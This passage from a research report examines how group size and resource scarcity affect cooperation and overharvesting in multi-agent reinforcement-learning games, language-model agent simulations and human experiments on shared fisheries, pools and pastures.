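This calculation treats D as fixed, but D depends on the stock, as in the eight-site Harvest patch described earlier. If D rises fast enough as the stock shrinks, a larger group may reduce the stock to a lower level without emptying it.

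The calculation also leaves out how other users respond. If a neighbour catches the fish you spare, sparing it saves nothing, so you lose less than D/N by taking it. You lose more than D/N if your neighbours match your restraint or respond to your overfishing by overfishing themselves.

Sanctions and communication can also change the outcome. With ten users, the extra fish brings a net gain of only 0.4, so an expected fine slightly above that makes taking it unprofitable. Users who can talk to one another can decide all ten catches together, and each of them does better if nobody takes an extra fish than if everyone does.

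### More agents in Harvest

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) varied the number of agents in a grid-world version of Harvest and found that a single agent performed best. Several agents should in principle be able to match or exceed its reward, but once there were enough of them, each bore so little of the future loss that it had an incentive to overharvest. The agents then quickly ate all the apples, and none could regrow.

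Adding agents did no such harm in two other games in the same work. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if agents keep a river clean, the total reward rose steadily with the number of agents, but the game's rules also make apples grow faster in larger groups. In Externality Mushrooms, harvesting mushrooms causes more to appear, so additional harvesters help supply the others. A rising total doesn't show that the agents in either game did as well as they could, since they may still have cleaned too little or picked too few of the mushrooms that benefit everyone.

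The Harvest result fits the D/N calculation, but adding agents to a limited supply of apples also leaves fewer apples for each agent. To find out whether group size matters apart from crowding, researchers need to increase the resource in proportion to the number of agents.

### A fishery that grows with the group

Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, simulated a fishery of this kind with 2 to 64 agents. Left alone, the fish settle at an equilibrium stock S. At each step, every agent chooses an effort between 0 and a maximum E, which the researchers set at 1. If the current stock is *s*, the catch is

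catch = combined effort × *s* / 2S,

up to the whole stock. (The multiplier *s*/2S also stops rising at 1.) The same effort therefore catches twice as many fish when the lake holds twice as many. The agents divide the catch in proportion to their efforts, and their reward is the fish they receive. If *x* fish remain, the next stock is

*x* · e^(r(1 − *x*/S)),

where r is the growth rate. When few fish remain, they multiply by nearly e^r at each step, or about 2.72 when r is 1. When *x* equals S, they don't grow at all.

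For example, suppose eight agents fish a full lake with an equilibrium stock of 8, and each uses half its maximum effort. The combined effort is 4, so they catch 4 × 8/16 = 2 fish. The stock then grows from 6 to about 7.7.

If all N agents fish at full effort, they remove a fraction NE/2S of the stock at every step. A badly depleted stock can recover from this only if the fraction left, multiplied by e^r, is greater than 1. Danassis and colleagues derive two thresholds from these equations:

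- Full effort by everyone is sustainable if S is above e^r NE / (2(e^r − 1)).
- Full effort by everyone empties the lake in a single step if S is at or below NE/2.

With r and E both equal to 1, the thresholds are about 6.3 and 4 fish for eight agents, and about 50.6 and 32 for 64 agents. Both rise in exact proportion to group size, at about 0.79 and 0.5 fish per agent. A multiplier on the first threshold sets how scarce the fish are. At a multiplier of 1, the stock is just large enough to withstand everyone fishing at full effort. Below about 0.63, full effort empties the lake at once.

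Each agent sees only its own last effort and reward, not the stock, how many others are fishing or what they are doing. The agents learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Their discount factor is 0.99. Training lasts for up to 5,000 episodes, and each episode ends after 500 steps or when almost no fish remain.

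The table below gives episode length at the end of training, averaged over eight repetitions. Every group in a row has the same equilibrium stock per agent.

| Multiplier | 2 agents | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 463 | 482 | 240 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 500 | 499 | 500 | 500 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 500 | 499 | 499 | 500 | 71 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 201 | 22 |
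| 0.9 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 275 | 53 |
| 1.0 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Larger groups needed more fish *per agent* to avoid collapse. Groups of up to 16 sustained the fish stock at a multiplier of 0.6, where full effort would have emptied the lake in one step, so they must have learned to hold back. Groups of 32 and 64 reliably reached the end of the episode at step 500 only at a multiplier of 1.0, where they could do so without holding back.

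The largest groups seem to have learned no restraint. At a multiplier of 0.7, the fish lasted ten steps with 64 agents, the same number the equations give if every agent fishes at full effort from the start.

Even when every group lasted for 500 steps, agents in large groups caught far fewer fish each. At a multiplier of 1.0, each agent caught about 112 fish over the episode in a pair, about 60 in a group of eight, and fewer than 5 in a group of 64. According to the equations, agents in a group of any size could have caught about 130 each by fishing steadily at a little over two-thirds of full effort. The largest groups avoided emptying the lake but kept the stock so low that there was very little to catch.

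### Incentives or learning?

The D/N calculation predicts this result, because an agent among 64 bears only 1/64 of the damage it does. But large groups also make learning harder, which could produce the same result even if each agent would gain from restraint.

Suppose an agent cuts its effort by 0.2 to see what happens, while every other agent randomly varies its own effort by about as much. The others' variations partly cancel, so their combined size grows with the square root of their number, from about 0.5 in a group of eight to 1.6 in a group of 64. The effect of the agent's cut is therefore three times harder to detect in the larger group.

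Useful experiments may also require many agents to act together. If each agent independently has an even chance of using less of the resource, all the agents in a group of eight will do so about once in 256 tries, compared with about once in 18 billion billion for a group of 64. Danassis and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the probability of agents adjusting their policies in the right direction falls exponentially as their number grows.

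Giving all the agents the same goal is one way to isolate the learning problem, because it removes the incentive to overuse the resource. *Crafting Desirable Climate Trajectories with RL Explored Socio-Environmental Simulations* (2024) describes agents that shared the goal of steering a simulated world to a sustainable state. Groups of different sizes could do this consistently, but training took longer as the number of agents rose from two to eight. The researchers did not have the computing power to train the larger groups until their behaviour settled, so it is uncertain how much longer those groups need.

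Agents with a common goal may also have to work out how to divide the catch. *Kant-Q* (2026) tests learning agents in a lake that holds 20 tons of fish per agent, where the fish left after each monthly harvest double in number, up to that limit. The best plan is for each agent to take 10 tons a month, or 120 tons over a year. Agents that learned separately but were rewarded for the group's total catch kept the lake stocked for all 12 months and averaged 113 tons each. They learned how much the group should take but split it unequally, and individual agents took more than their sustainable share in 16% of cases.

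The Kant-Q method avoids this problem by learning a single action that all agents take. Each agent then catches exactly 120 tons. An agent can't consider overfishing while the others hold back, so the method removes both the temptation to overfish and the coordination problem.

People also find coordination harder in large groups, even without a conflict of interest. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), groups of people and groups of large language models tried to reach a common target through repeated guesses, with feedback only on the group's combined result. Both did worse as groups grew, and the language models often deteriorated more. Some people, but none of the language models, kept the same guess throughout a game. More people did this in larger groups, which left fewer players who needed to coordinate.

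Danassis and colleagues did not train their fishers on a shared reward, so their grid combines the effects of incentives and learning. However, they did introduce a change that made learning easier without altering the rewards.

### Taking turns by a meaningless clock

The change was to let every agent see a shared clock, a number that rises by one at each step and returns to 1 after reaching its maximum. The clock starts at a random point in each episode and is unrelated to the fish. In most of the experiments, its maximum equaled the number of agents.

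The agents began to use the clock to take turns. In one group of four, two agents learned to fish when the clock showed 1 or 3, and the other two when it showed 2 or 4. Under the same conditions, a group without the clock also sustained the fish stock, but all four agents fished at every step, at about 40% of full effort.

Danassis and colleagues found this difference consistently in the scarcest setting in which each group size could avoid collapse. Without the clock, 84% of agents in groups of 8 and 16 made a moderate effort at any given step, while every agent in groups of 32 and 64 fished at or near full effort. With the clock, agents split into those fishing hard and those barely fishing (about 30% and 61% in groups of eight, for example). Turn-taking reduced the number of agents harvesting at once, as the beam did in the 2017 Harvest experiment, but agents didn't have to shoot one another.

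A clock with more steps than there are agents also lets them all stop fishing for part of each cycle. Two agents with a three-step clock learned to take turns fishing on the first two steps and rest on the third, which gave the fish time to recover. This resembles the best strategy for a single owner who doesn't discount the future, which Danassis and colleagues proved is to switch between full effort and none. Calculating when to switch, however, requires knowing the size of the stock.

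With the clock, groups of 32 lasted the full episode at multipliers of 0.7 and above, compared with 1.0 and above without it. Groups of 64 did so at 0.9 and above. On average, the clock widened the range of multipliers at which groups could sustain the fish by 46% and raised the group's total catch by 258%. The largest increase in catch, more than 3,300%, was in a group of eight that had collapsed within about 11 steps without the clock.

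The average catch per agent at a multiplier of 1.0 shows how much the clock helped large groups.

| Agents | Without clock | With clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 112 | 115 |
| 4 | 85 | 93 |
| 8 | 60 | 66 |
| 16 | 37 | 43 |
| 32 | 19 | 54 |
| 64 | 5 | 84 |

The clock helped even when its count did not match the number of agents. With 32 agents, clocks that counted to 16, 23, 32, 41 or 48 all raised the total catch at least threefold on average under moderate scarcity. The clock did not make the division of the catch noticeably less equal. But it did little for groups that already had plenty of fish, and pairs of agents did slightly worse with it at two of the scarcer settings. At a multiplier of 0.8, 64 agents with the clock still ran out of fish after about 67 steps.

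The clock changes neither the rewards nor the number of agents, and an agent that fishes out of turn still bears only 1/N of the damage. The clock's success therefore suggests that difficulty in learning caused much of the collapse in large groups. The clock may also help with incentives, because it allows stable patterns of behaviour that are impossible without a common signal. With traffic lights, for example, a driver gains little from crossing on red when the other drivers are crossing on green.

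Danassis and colleagues call the turn-taking a convention, meaning a customary and expected pattern that sustains itself. The agents show restraint on their idle turns, but their restraint isn't a norm by this report's test because they can't see or punish whoever fishes out of turn.

The results also depend on the learning method. When Danassis and colleagues replaced PPO with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), they found no sustainable policies in any setting, with or without the clock. They suspect that PPO succeeds because it limits the size of each policy change, which makes a catastrophic change less likely. The multipliers in the grid are therefore limits for these learners, and a different algorithm might do better or worse.

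### Hundreds of language-model agents

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied much larger groups by asking language models to write strategies in advance. Three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) each described a strategy in words, then turned it into a program. Half the prompts asked for a strategy that put the group first ("Collective"), and half for one that put the individual first ("Selfish"). The researchers collected 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in all.

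In the commons game, a program chooses between restrained and intensive harvesting in each of 20 rounds. It sees the remaining stock and how many others held back in the previous round, but not which ones. If everyone holds back, together they take half the stock and it grows back completely. If everyone harvests intensively, they take it all and it never recovers. The starting stock is four units per player, whatever the group size.

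The rules imply that when the stock is full and everyone else holds back, a player gains two extra units by harvesting intensively once. If everyone then holds back, a group of four loses about 2.8 units in later rounds, of which the player bears about 0.7 units. A group of 64 loses about two units, of which the player bears only about 0.03. Harvesting intensively therefore leaves the player better off in both groups, but by more in the larger one.

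Willis and colleagues first mixed each model's Collective and Selfish strategies in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. They measured the group's total payoff on a scale from the worst possible outcome to the best. Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four, whatever the mixture, but in groups of 64 even an all-Collective group reached only 50% of the scale. Claude's and GPT's Collective strategies did well together at every group size, while groups with a Selfish majority did worse as they grew.

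The programs' rules stayed fixed during play, so these declines can't be explained by agents experimenting at the same time. Gemini's Collective strategies were less cooperative than those of the other two models, and a rule that works among four players may fail among 64. The instruction to put the group first was not enough to protect a large commons.

The researchers then simulated 512 users who chose a model and an attitude, observed one another's payoffs and tended to copy those who were doing better. After 2,000 rounds of copying, with occasional random changes, group size had a large effect in all three games. The public-goods game doubles players' contributions and divides the total equally among everyone. In the collective-risk game, at least half the players must contribute to prevent a disaster.

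| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Group payoff, groups of 4 | Group payoff, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the difference in the commons and public-goods games partly to chance variation between small groups. If half of all users are Collective, about one in 16 random groups of four contains only Collective users. Such groups earn a lot, which encourages other users to copy them. A random group of 64 almost never contains only Collective users, so Selfish users almost always have someone to exploit.

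The 91% payoff in the commons came partly from Selfish strategies that happened to work well in small groups. In groups of four, Gemini strategies made up 84% of the population, and nearly half of them were Selfish. Having each user play 16 games per round of copying instead of four hardly changed the results. Changing how strongly users favoured higher payoffs had more effect, but larger groups were still riskier.

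The agents in these simulations can't communicate, build reputations or revise their strategies during play. The researchers also ran the models at low reasoning effort to save money, so stronger models might write better rules for large groups, though they would still face the same incentives.

### Large groups of people

Laboratory experiments with people can separate the effect of group size from the effect of weaker individual incentives. In public-goods experiments, participants decide how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of 4 and 10. The larger groups did worse when each person's return from a contribution fell as the group grew. When that return stayed the same, they found no evidence that group size itself mattered.

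*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) extended this work to groups of 40 and 100 students. Each student received 50 tokens in each of ten rounds. A token paid the student one cent if kept. If contributed, it paid every member of the group, including the contributor, either 0.3 or 0.75 cents, depending on the experiment. A student therefore earned more in any given round by keeping tokens, but the group earned more if students contributed them.

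At a return of 0.3 cents, groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share of their tokens than groups of 4 and 10. At 0.75 cents, group size made no discernible difference. Most students played for extra course credit over several days, but three groups of 40 that played for cash in a single session contributed even more.

Free-riding was still common. By the last round, between 35% and 40% of the students in two groups of 100 contributed nothing, while another 15% to 20% contributed everything. Students who entered no decision were also counted as contributing nothing.

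Large groups had more to gain from cooperation in this design. At a return of 0.3 cents, a token contributed in a group of four produces 1.2 cents in total, while a token contributed in a group of 100 produces 30 cents. If everyone contributes everything instead of nothing, each person gains 10 cents per round in the small group and $14.50 in the large one. People may contribute more when the possible gain is this large, even though a contributor's own return from a token is the same in both groups.

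A commons lacks this advantage because users divide the fish that restraint produces. If sparing one fish produces D fish later, each of N users gets D/N, which shrinks as the group grows. The closer parallel is therefore the condition in which Isaac and Walker let the return fall with group size, and larger groups did worse. The return also falls in the public-goods game of Willis and colleagues, where a contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. These experiments suggest that diluted incentives do more harm than the number of people itself.

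### Why a middle size may work best

Outside the laboratory, larger groups may also have more people to protect a resource. In the Wolong Nature Reserve in Sichuan, China, a conservation programme pays rural households to guard parcels of forest against illegal logging. *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2013) compared groups of 1 to 16 households.

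The reserve's managers assigned the groups and parcels, so households could not choose to group with people they trusted. Each group decided how to organise its patrols. If the managers found illegal logging on a parcel, every household in the group lost some of its payment, unless the group had reported the culprit.

Households did the most monitoring in groups of eight or nine, at about 9.2 days of labour each per year. Forest cover also grew most on parcels watched by nine households, by an estimated 15.8% between 2001 and 2007.

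Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to two opposing effects. After they allowed for other factors, adding a household to a group made any given household 15% more likely to do no monitoring. But it also strengthened enforcement within the group by 10%, and groups with strong enforcement had 52% less free-riding. Larger groups have more people to patrol and to check on one another. Their members may also face more pressure not to shirk, because shirking risks damaging relationships with more neighbours. Beyond eight or nine households, the additional free-riding outweighed these benefits.

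The evidence for this exact size is limited. The managers gave distant parcels to larger groups and paid those groups slightly more, although Yang and colleagues found that neither difference explained the pattern. Their analysis also used a curve that can have only one peak, and very few parcels had the largest groups. The peak remained when they left out the two parcels with 15 and 16 households. They expect the best size to vary from place to place, since it depends on how quickly free-riding and enforcement increase as groups grow.

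A theoretical model by Wang and Zudenkova (2014) produces a similar pattern in groups whose members meet repeatedly and are sometimes unable to contribute. Adding members to a small group strengthens the incentive to cooperate, but in a large group the incentive to free-ride outweighs it.

The agents in the simulated fishery have no comparable way to benefit from a larger group. They have no boundary to patrol, no costs to share and no way to detect or punish overfishing, so each additional agent adds only more harvesting and more noise. The results are therefore weak evidence about human groups that can use extra members to enforce their rules.

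## Scarcity: how much there is to share

In the simulated fishery, groups of 16 learned to hold back when fish were fairly scarce, but emptied the lake when fish were scarcer still. Scarcity can give agents a reason to hold back or leave them no chance to learn to. Which happens depends partly on the kind of scarcity, since the word can mean a small stock, slow regrowth or little for each user.

### Small stock, slow regrowth, little per head

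In this example, a lake holds at most 100 fish. Each month people fish, and then the remaining fish double, up to that limit. Five people can each take 10 fish a month without depleting the lake. Each of the other rows in this table changes one thing, which cuts the steady catch to about two fish per person.

| Lake | Stock | Monthly growth | Users | Steady catch each | Fish lost next month if someone takes one extra | Taker's share of that loss |
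|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 100 | 100% | 5 | 10 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Small stock | 20 | 100% | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Slow regrowth | 100 | 10% | 5 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.22 |
| Little per head | 100 | 100% | 25 | 2 | 2 | 0.08 |

The small stock is the easiest of these problems to solve. If all five people stop fishing for three months, the lake fills with fish again. Each of them gives up six fish, then catches eight more every month from then on.

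Slow regrowth offers no such advantage, because the lake is already full. It also makes waiting less worthwhile. A fish left in the water becomes only 1.1 fish next month, so even a sole owner does better to take everything at once if a fish next month is worth less than about 0.91 of a fish today. Where fish double each month, that threshold falls to 0.5.

With 25 users, the lake is as productive as ever, but the damage from an extra fish is diluted, as in any large group.

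A resource can also be scarce because each user needs more. In the 2026 experiment *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, five language-model agents share a lake that works like the one in the table, and each needs seven fish per round. At a capacity of 100, the lake can supply 50 fish per round, against a total need of 35. In the harshest version, capacity falls to 56 and the supply to 28. An agent that can't cover a shortfall from its savings drops out permanently, so careful harvesting alone cannot keep all five from dropping out.

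Experiments often change several kinds of scarcity at once. In Harvest, for example, a patch with few apples also regrows slowly. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), in which language-model agents draw on a shared energy reserve, varies them separately. It holds the agents' total demand at 11 kWh per round and changes only the regeneration rate, so that the reserve can replace at most 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh. A further condition restores fast regeneration and raises demand to 16.2 kWh, which exceeds peak regrowth by about 20%, as in the slowest-growing condition. Comparing these two conditions separates the effect of slow regrowth from that of high demand.

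### Aggression in the Gathering game

Leibo and colleagues studied slow regrowth in Gathering, a game in which two agents collect apples. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and the apple returns after a fixed number of steps. Each agent can fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a set time. A hit brings no reward or penalty, so the only reason to shoot is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

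The researchers varied the delay before apples returned and how long a rival stayed out of play. They trained agents in each combination for 40 million steps (40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps). They measured aggression as the number of times agents fired divided by the time both agents were in play.

Agents became highly aggressive, firing at rivals more often, when apples returned slowly or when a hit removed the rival for a long time. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed how often agents fired, it almost always made them fire more.

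Both delays matter, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an agent can pick at most one apple every two steps. If apples return at a rate of one per step, both agents can pick at full speed, and neither gains by removing the other. If they return at 0.4 per step, each agent gets 0.2 per step when they share, and an agent alone gets 0.4. Removing the rival for five steps then gains an agent one extra apple, and removing it for 50 steps gains ten. Aiming also takes little time away from picking when apples are scarce, because an agent that could pick 0.5 apples per step but finds only 0.2 is idle more than half the time.

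Leibo and colleagues found that agents had no motive to shoot when apples grew back faster than an agent could collect them. Even agents with high discount factors, which otherwise shot more, did not learn to shoot.

Shooting is also the harder skill, because an aggressive agent has to hit a moving target, while a peaceful one can attend to the apples and almost ignore its rival. Agents with larger neural networks shot more. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience shot less, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to extra practice helping agents dodge the beam more than it helps them aim it. A low rate of fire may therefore mean that agents have a motive to shoot but lack the skill, or face rivals that are hard to hit.

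### Extracting the payoffs

To find out what kind of dilemma Gathering is, the researchers compared cooperative and defecting policies. They took the cooperative policies from settings with plentiful apples and brief removals, where agents had learned to be peaceful, and the defecting policies from settings with scarce apples and long removals.

For each combination of delays, they then matched randomly drawn policies for one episode at a time until the average returns settled. An agent that had learned to be peaceful when apples were plentiful might therefore face an aggressive rival in a game where apples were scarce.

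Most of the settings that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas, which involve both greed and fear. These invented returns for one episode show how that happens.

| Your return | Rival is peaceful | Rival shoots |
|---|---|---|
| You are peaceful | 200 | 40 |
| You shoot | 340 | 170 |

The greed is the temptation to score 340 by removing a peaceful rival and taking most of the apples. The fear is of scoring only 40 by staying peaceful against an aggressive rival, when an aggressive agent would score 170. Two aggressive agents keep removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does.

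Both agents get more reward from peace than from fighting (200 against 170), but the gap in this example is deliberately small. Fighting in Gathering lowers the combined harvest only by wasting the agents' time. If one agent can pick nearly all the apples by itself, two agents that take turns removing each other may do about as well as two peaceful ones. Leibo and colleagues found that some settings were not dilemmas, either because mutual peace did not bring more reward than mutual aggression or because neither greed nor fear gave the agents a reason to fight.

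In Gathering, each apple grows back after its delay no matter how many others have been taken, so the agents cannot overharvest, and a "cooperator" can pick every apple it sees. The result is good evidence that scarcity can lead learning agents into conflict, but it is not evidence about whether scarcity leads them to conserve. In Harvest, conflict and conservation can even go together. Perolat and colleagues credit the apples' recovery to shooting, which counts as defection in Gathering.

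Scarcity may also change which dilemma the agents face in Harvest. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) reports payoffs for a two-agent version. Each agent earned about 0.3 per step when neither fired and both sometimes waited for apples to regrow, and about 0.06 when both fired and stripped the map. Because the defectors shot as well as overharvested, these payoffs don't show how much of the loss came from each behavior. The researchers conclude that Harvest can be a Prisoner's Dilemma, depending on how many apples are available and how fast they regrow. Guo and colleagues, whose apples regrew much more slowly, found fear without greed.

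### Is there a best level of scarcity?

When apples are plentiful, agents gain nothing by sparing them. When apples are moderately scarce, overharvesting soon hurts the agents that do it, so restraint becomes worth learning. When apples are extremely scarce, a few mistakes during exploration can wipe them out before any agent discovers the benefit of sparing them. Restraint plotted against scarcity would therefore form an inverted U.

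*Eco-evolutionary games for harvesting self-renewing common resource* (2022) gives a good theoretical reason to expect restraint to matter most when the resource grows at an intermediate rate. In its model, some individuals harvest at a low rate and others at a high rate. If the resource grows more slowly than the low rate, it collapses whatever the mix of individuals. If it grows faster than the high rate, even a population that harvests entirely at the high rate depletes it only in part. Behaviour determines whether the resource survives only when its growth rate lies between the two.

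If a patch is down to its last apple and an exploring agent has a 10% chance of taking it by accident on each visit, the apple has about a 12% chance of surviving 20 visits. A patch with five apples can lose one and grow it back. The simulation restores the apples at the start of the next episode, so the agent can try again, but it may go through hundreds of episodes without ever seeing how much a surviving patch yields.

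Wang, Hua and Liu (2026), in *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback*, examined a related race between learning and depletion. In their model, agents on a network repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect with their neighbours, and learn how much each choice pays. Cooperation restores a shared resource and defection depletes it. The state of the resource, *n*, runs from 0 (gone) to 1 (full). If a share *x* of the population cooperates, then at the model's standard settings *n* changes in each round by

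*n*(1 − *n*)(3*x* − 1)/ε.

The resource therefore grows when more than a third of the population cooperates. A larger ε makes it change more slowly. With the resource half full and 20% cooperating, *n* falls by 0.01 in a round if ε is 10. If ε is 0.1, the calculated drop is 1, which is more than the 0.5 that is left, so the resource is gone in one round. Once at 0, it never recovers.

Wang and colleagues started with little cooperation and tried several values of ε. In one version of the model, cooperation is the better choice when the resource is rich, and defection is better when it is depleted. The resource disappeared when ε was 0.1, 2 or 5, and cooperation stayed low. When ε was 10, cooperation had time to spread, and the resource recovered almost completely. In the opposite version, cooperation is the better choice when the resource is depleted. The fastest resource still vanished in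 the first round, and the agents learned to cooperate after it was gone.

In this model, a resource that regrows slowly also declines slowly, which gives the agents longer to learn. In most fisheries, people could still catch slow-growing fish quickly. This difference may explain why the result seems to contradict the lake example, in which slow regrowth discouraged restraint. We also can't use the model to learn whether scarcity encourages cooperation, because the researchers built the answer into the payoffs of each version.

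*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) reports an experiment that found an inverted U, though in trade rather than restraint. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet controlled 16 agents that could gather food, move, rest, train, trade and attack one another. Each agent used up a fixed amount of food per turn and died if it ran out. Pasichnyk raised that amount and kept the food supply the same. The trades per turn in this table are the number of trades divided by the length of the game.

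| Food needed per turn | Trades | Turns played | Trades per turn | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first run) | 11 | 60 | 0.18 | 3 |
| 2 (second run) | 12 | 60 | 0.20 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 60 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 5 | 29 | 60 | 0.48 | 2 |
| 6 | 16 | 58 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 7 | 8 | 20 | 0.40 | 1 |

The total number of trades peaked when agents needed a moderate amount of food per turn, but much of the fall at higher requirements came from agents dying sooner. Per turn, they traded twice as often at the highest requirement as at the lowest. The peak of 29 trades could also be a fluke, because each requirement above 2 units was run only once. Food was scarce even at the lowest requirement, since the sources produced 24 units per turn, enough for only 12 of the 16 agents. As in Gathering, food kept reappearing however much the agents took, so the experiment can't show whether they would have conserved it.

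*Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (2024) also tested language-model agents with very little to share, placing three of them in a confined space with a single apple tree. Agents with a cooperative "personality" kept some apples available slightly longer than the others did, but they did not earn more per head.

The evidence from agents that *restraint* follows an inverted U therefore comes mainly from the simulated fishery, though other studies support parts of the curve. Researchers also have a practical reason to avoid very scarce or very abundant resources, since games at either extreme pose little dilemma. Guo and colleagues, for example, set the rates at which iron and gold ore reappear in another of their games so that agents would make both selfish and cooperative choices. Results from games tuned this way may not hold in very rich or very poor environments.

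### Students with large and small pools

Osés-Eraso, Udina and Viladrich-Grau (2008), in *Environmental versus Human-Induced Scarcity in the Commons*, varied the size of a shared pool and left its growth rule alone. They divided 96 students at the Public University of Navarra in Spain into 24 groups of four, who could not talk to one another. Each game lasted up to 20 rounds. In every round, each student divided 20 points between two projects:

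- a point in project A earned the student 2 points and took 3 points out of the pool;
- a point in project B earned the student 1 point and added 0.75 points to the pool.

If the pool ran out, the game ended. If it lasted all 20 rounds, the four students divided what was left. Whatever the pool's size, it stayed level when each student put 4 points into project A.

Eight groups started with a pool of 2,400 points, eight with 1,200 and eight with 600. To make the pool last, students could put an average of no more than 12, 8 or 6 points per round, respectively, into project A. Students took less from smaller pools, and average harvests stayed close to these limits. But half the groups in each condition exhausted the pool, so smaller pools were no more likely to last.

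With only eight groups per condition, the identical survival rates could hide a sizeable difference. The evidence on how much individuals took is stronger, and it shows that people respond to the pool's starting size as well as to what remains. Osés-Eraso and colleagues compared students whose pools held 20 to 30 points for each remaining round. Students whose pools had started with 2,400 points put about 14 points into project A, compared with about 8 when the pool had started with 1,200 and 7 when it had started with 600.

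Their regressions show the same pattern. In one that controls for fixed differences between individuals, a pool smaller by 100 points was associated with a harvest about 0.8 points lower per student in groups that had started with 600 points, but only about 0.3 points lower in groups that had started with 2,400. But if the pool had shrunk by 100 points in the previous round, each student took about 1 to 4 points more in the next, depending on the statistical method. Groups that were already depleting their pool therefore tended to continue.

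How much people take may also depend on whether nature or other people caused the shortage. In *Scarcity or abundance caused by people or the environment*, Rutte, Wilke and Messick (1987) gave 72 people either a scarce or an abundant resource and told them that either nature or other people had made it so. Osés-Eraso and colleagues report that participants took more when the resource was abundant, and that the difference was larger when nature was responsible. Each participant made only one decision, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a shortage caused by others would lead to further overuse and worsening shortages.

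### Herders and irrigators

Long experience of scarcity may have different effects from a small pool in a laboratory. Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2014), in *Resource Scarcity and Antisocial Behavior*, studied livestock herders who share grazing land in southern Namibia. For geological reasons, one part of the region produces more plant matter than the other. Because the herders' grazing did not cause this difference, comparing the two areas is more informative than comparing well-kept pastures with ruined ones.

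Herders from both areas played a joy-of-destruction game, in which two anonymous participants can each destroy some of the other's income for no gain. The working paper *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation* (2013) reports that a substantial proportion were willing to do so, and Prediger and colleagues found that antisocial behaviour was more common among those with long exposure to scarcity. A learning agent in Gathering attacks a rival to get more apples, but these herders got no more grass or money by damaging others, so that kind of competition can't fully explain what they did.

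Other field experiments find that scarcity harms cooperation. Gatiso, Vollan and Nuppenau (2015), in *Resource scarcity and democratic elections in commons dilemmas*, had people in Ethiopia play a game about cutting trees in a communal forest, and those who faced scarcity cooperated less. Pfaff, Vélez and colleagues (2015), in *Framed field experiment on resource scarcity & extraction*, randomly assigned Colombian farmers to positions along an irrigation canal, where those upstream decide first. The researchers found that selfish responses to past scarcity could lead to selfish behaviour later.

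But a study of irrigation villages found the reverse. *Resource Scarcity Can Help Improve Local Cooperation* (2019), a brief from the research network Environment for Development, reports that villages with scarcer water managed their irrigation better and that their inhabitants contributed significantly more to the common good in an experimental game. Osés-Eraso and colleagues cite examples of villagers who seem to have begun limiting their use of forests because they saw the forests running short.

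Zaman, Jeuland and colleagues (2026) found that farmers in shared groundwater schemes mostly kept extracting as they had before and reacted little to past scarcity or to what their peers did. Inequality depended on when and how farmers got access to water as well as on how much there was. More trusting farmers adjusted more strongly when their position put them at a disadvantage.

The results of these studies are hard to put on a single curve because the studies measure different things under different kinds of scarcity. The same community could have herders who are willing to destroy a stranger's income and villagers who maintain their canal well. Poor grazing land limits what everyone can get, however well they manage it, while a village short of water may gain a great deal by scheduling its use and repairing leaks.

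### What a rule-breaker gains in a dry year

In *The resilience of social norms of cooperation under resource scarcity and inequality*, Nhim, Richter and Zhu (2019) write that Ostrom's 2009 work on social-ecological systems lists productivity and scarcity among the factors that affect collective action. They used a simulation to study how scarcity affects a norm of saving water. The simulation has no human participants, but it offers a useful explanation of why field results might disagree.

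In the simulation, 100 farmers share a river over a rainy season and a dry season. Water saved in the rainy season benefits everyone in the dry season, including those who saved none. Cooperators save water and punish the defectors they meet. A farmer who does worse than another may then copy the other's behaviour. Half the farmers start as cooperators. By default, punishing costs $400 and being punished costs $600.

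Each of the 100 simulation runs at each setting ended with either all the farmers cooperating or all of them defecting. When the average flow of water fell below its default of 700,000 cubic metres a year, defection took over across much of the range of conditions tested. When water was plentiful, cooperation usually survived. Defectors gain most in a dry year, because the cooperators are saving water that the defectors can take. When there is enough water for both seasons, breaking the norm brings so little extra profit that the punishment outweighs it.

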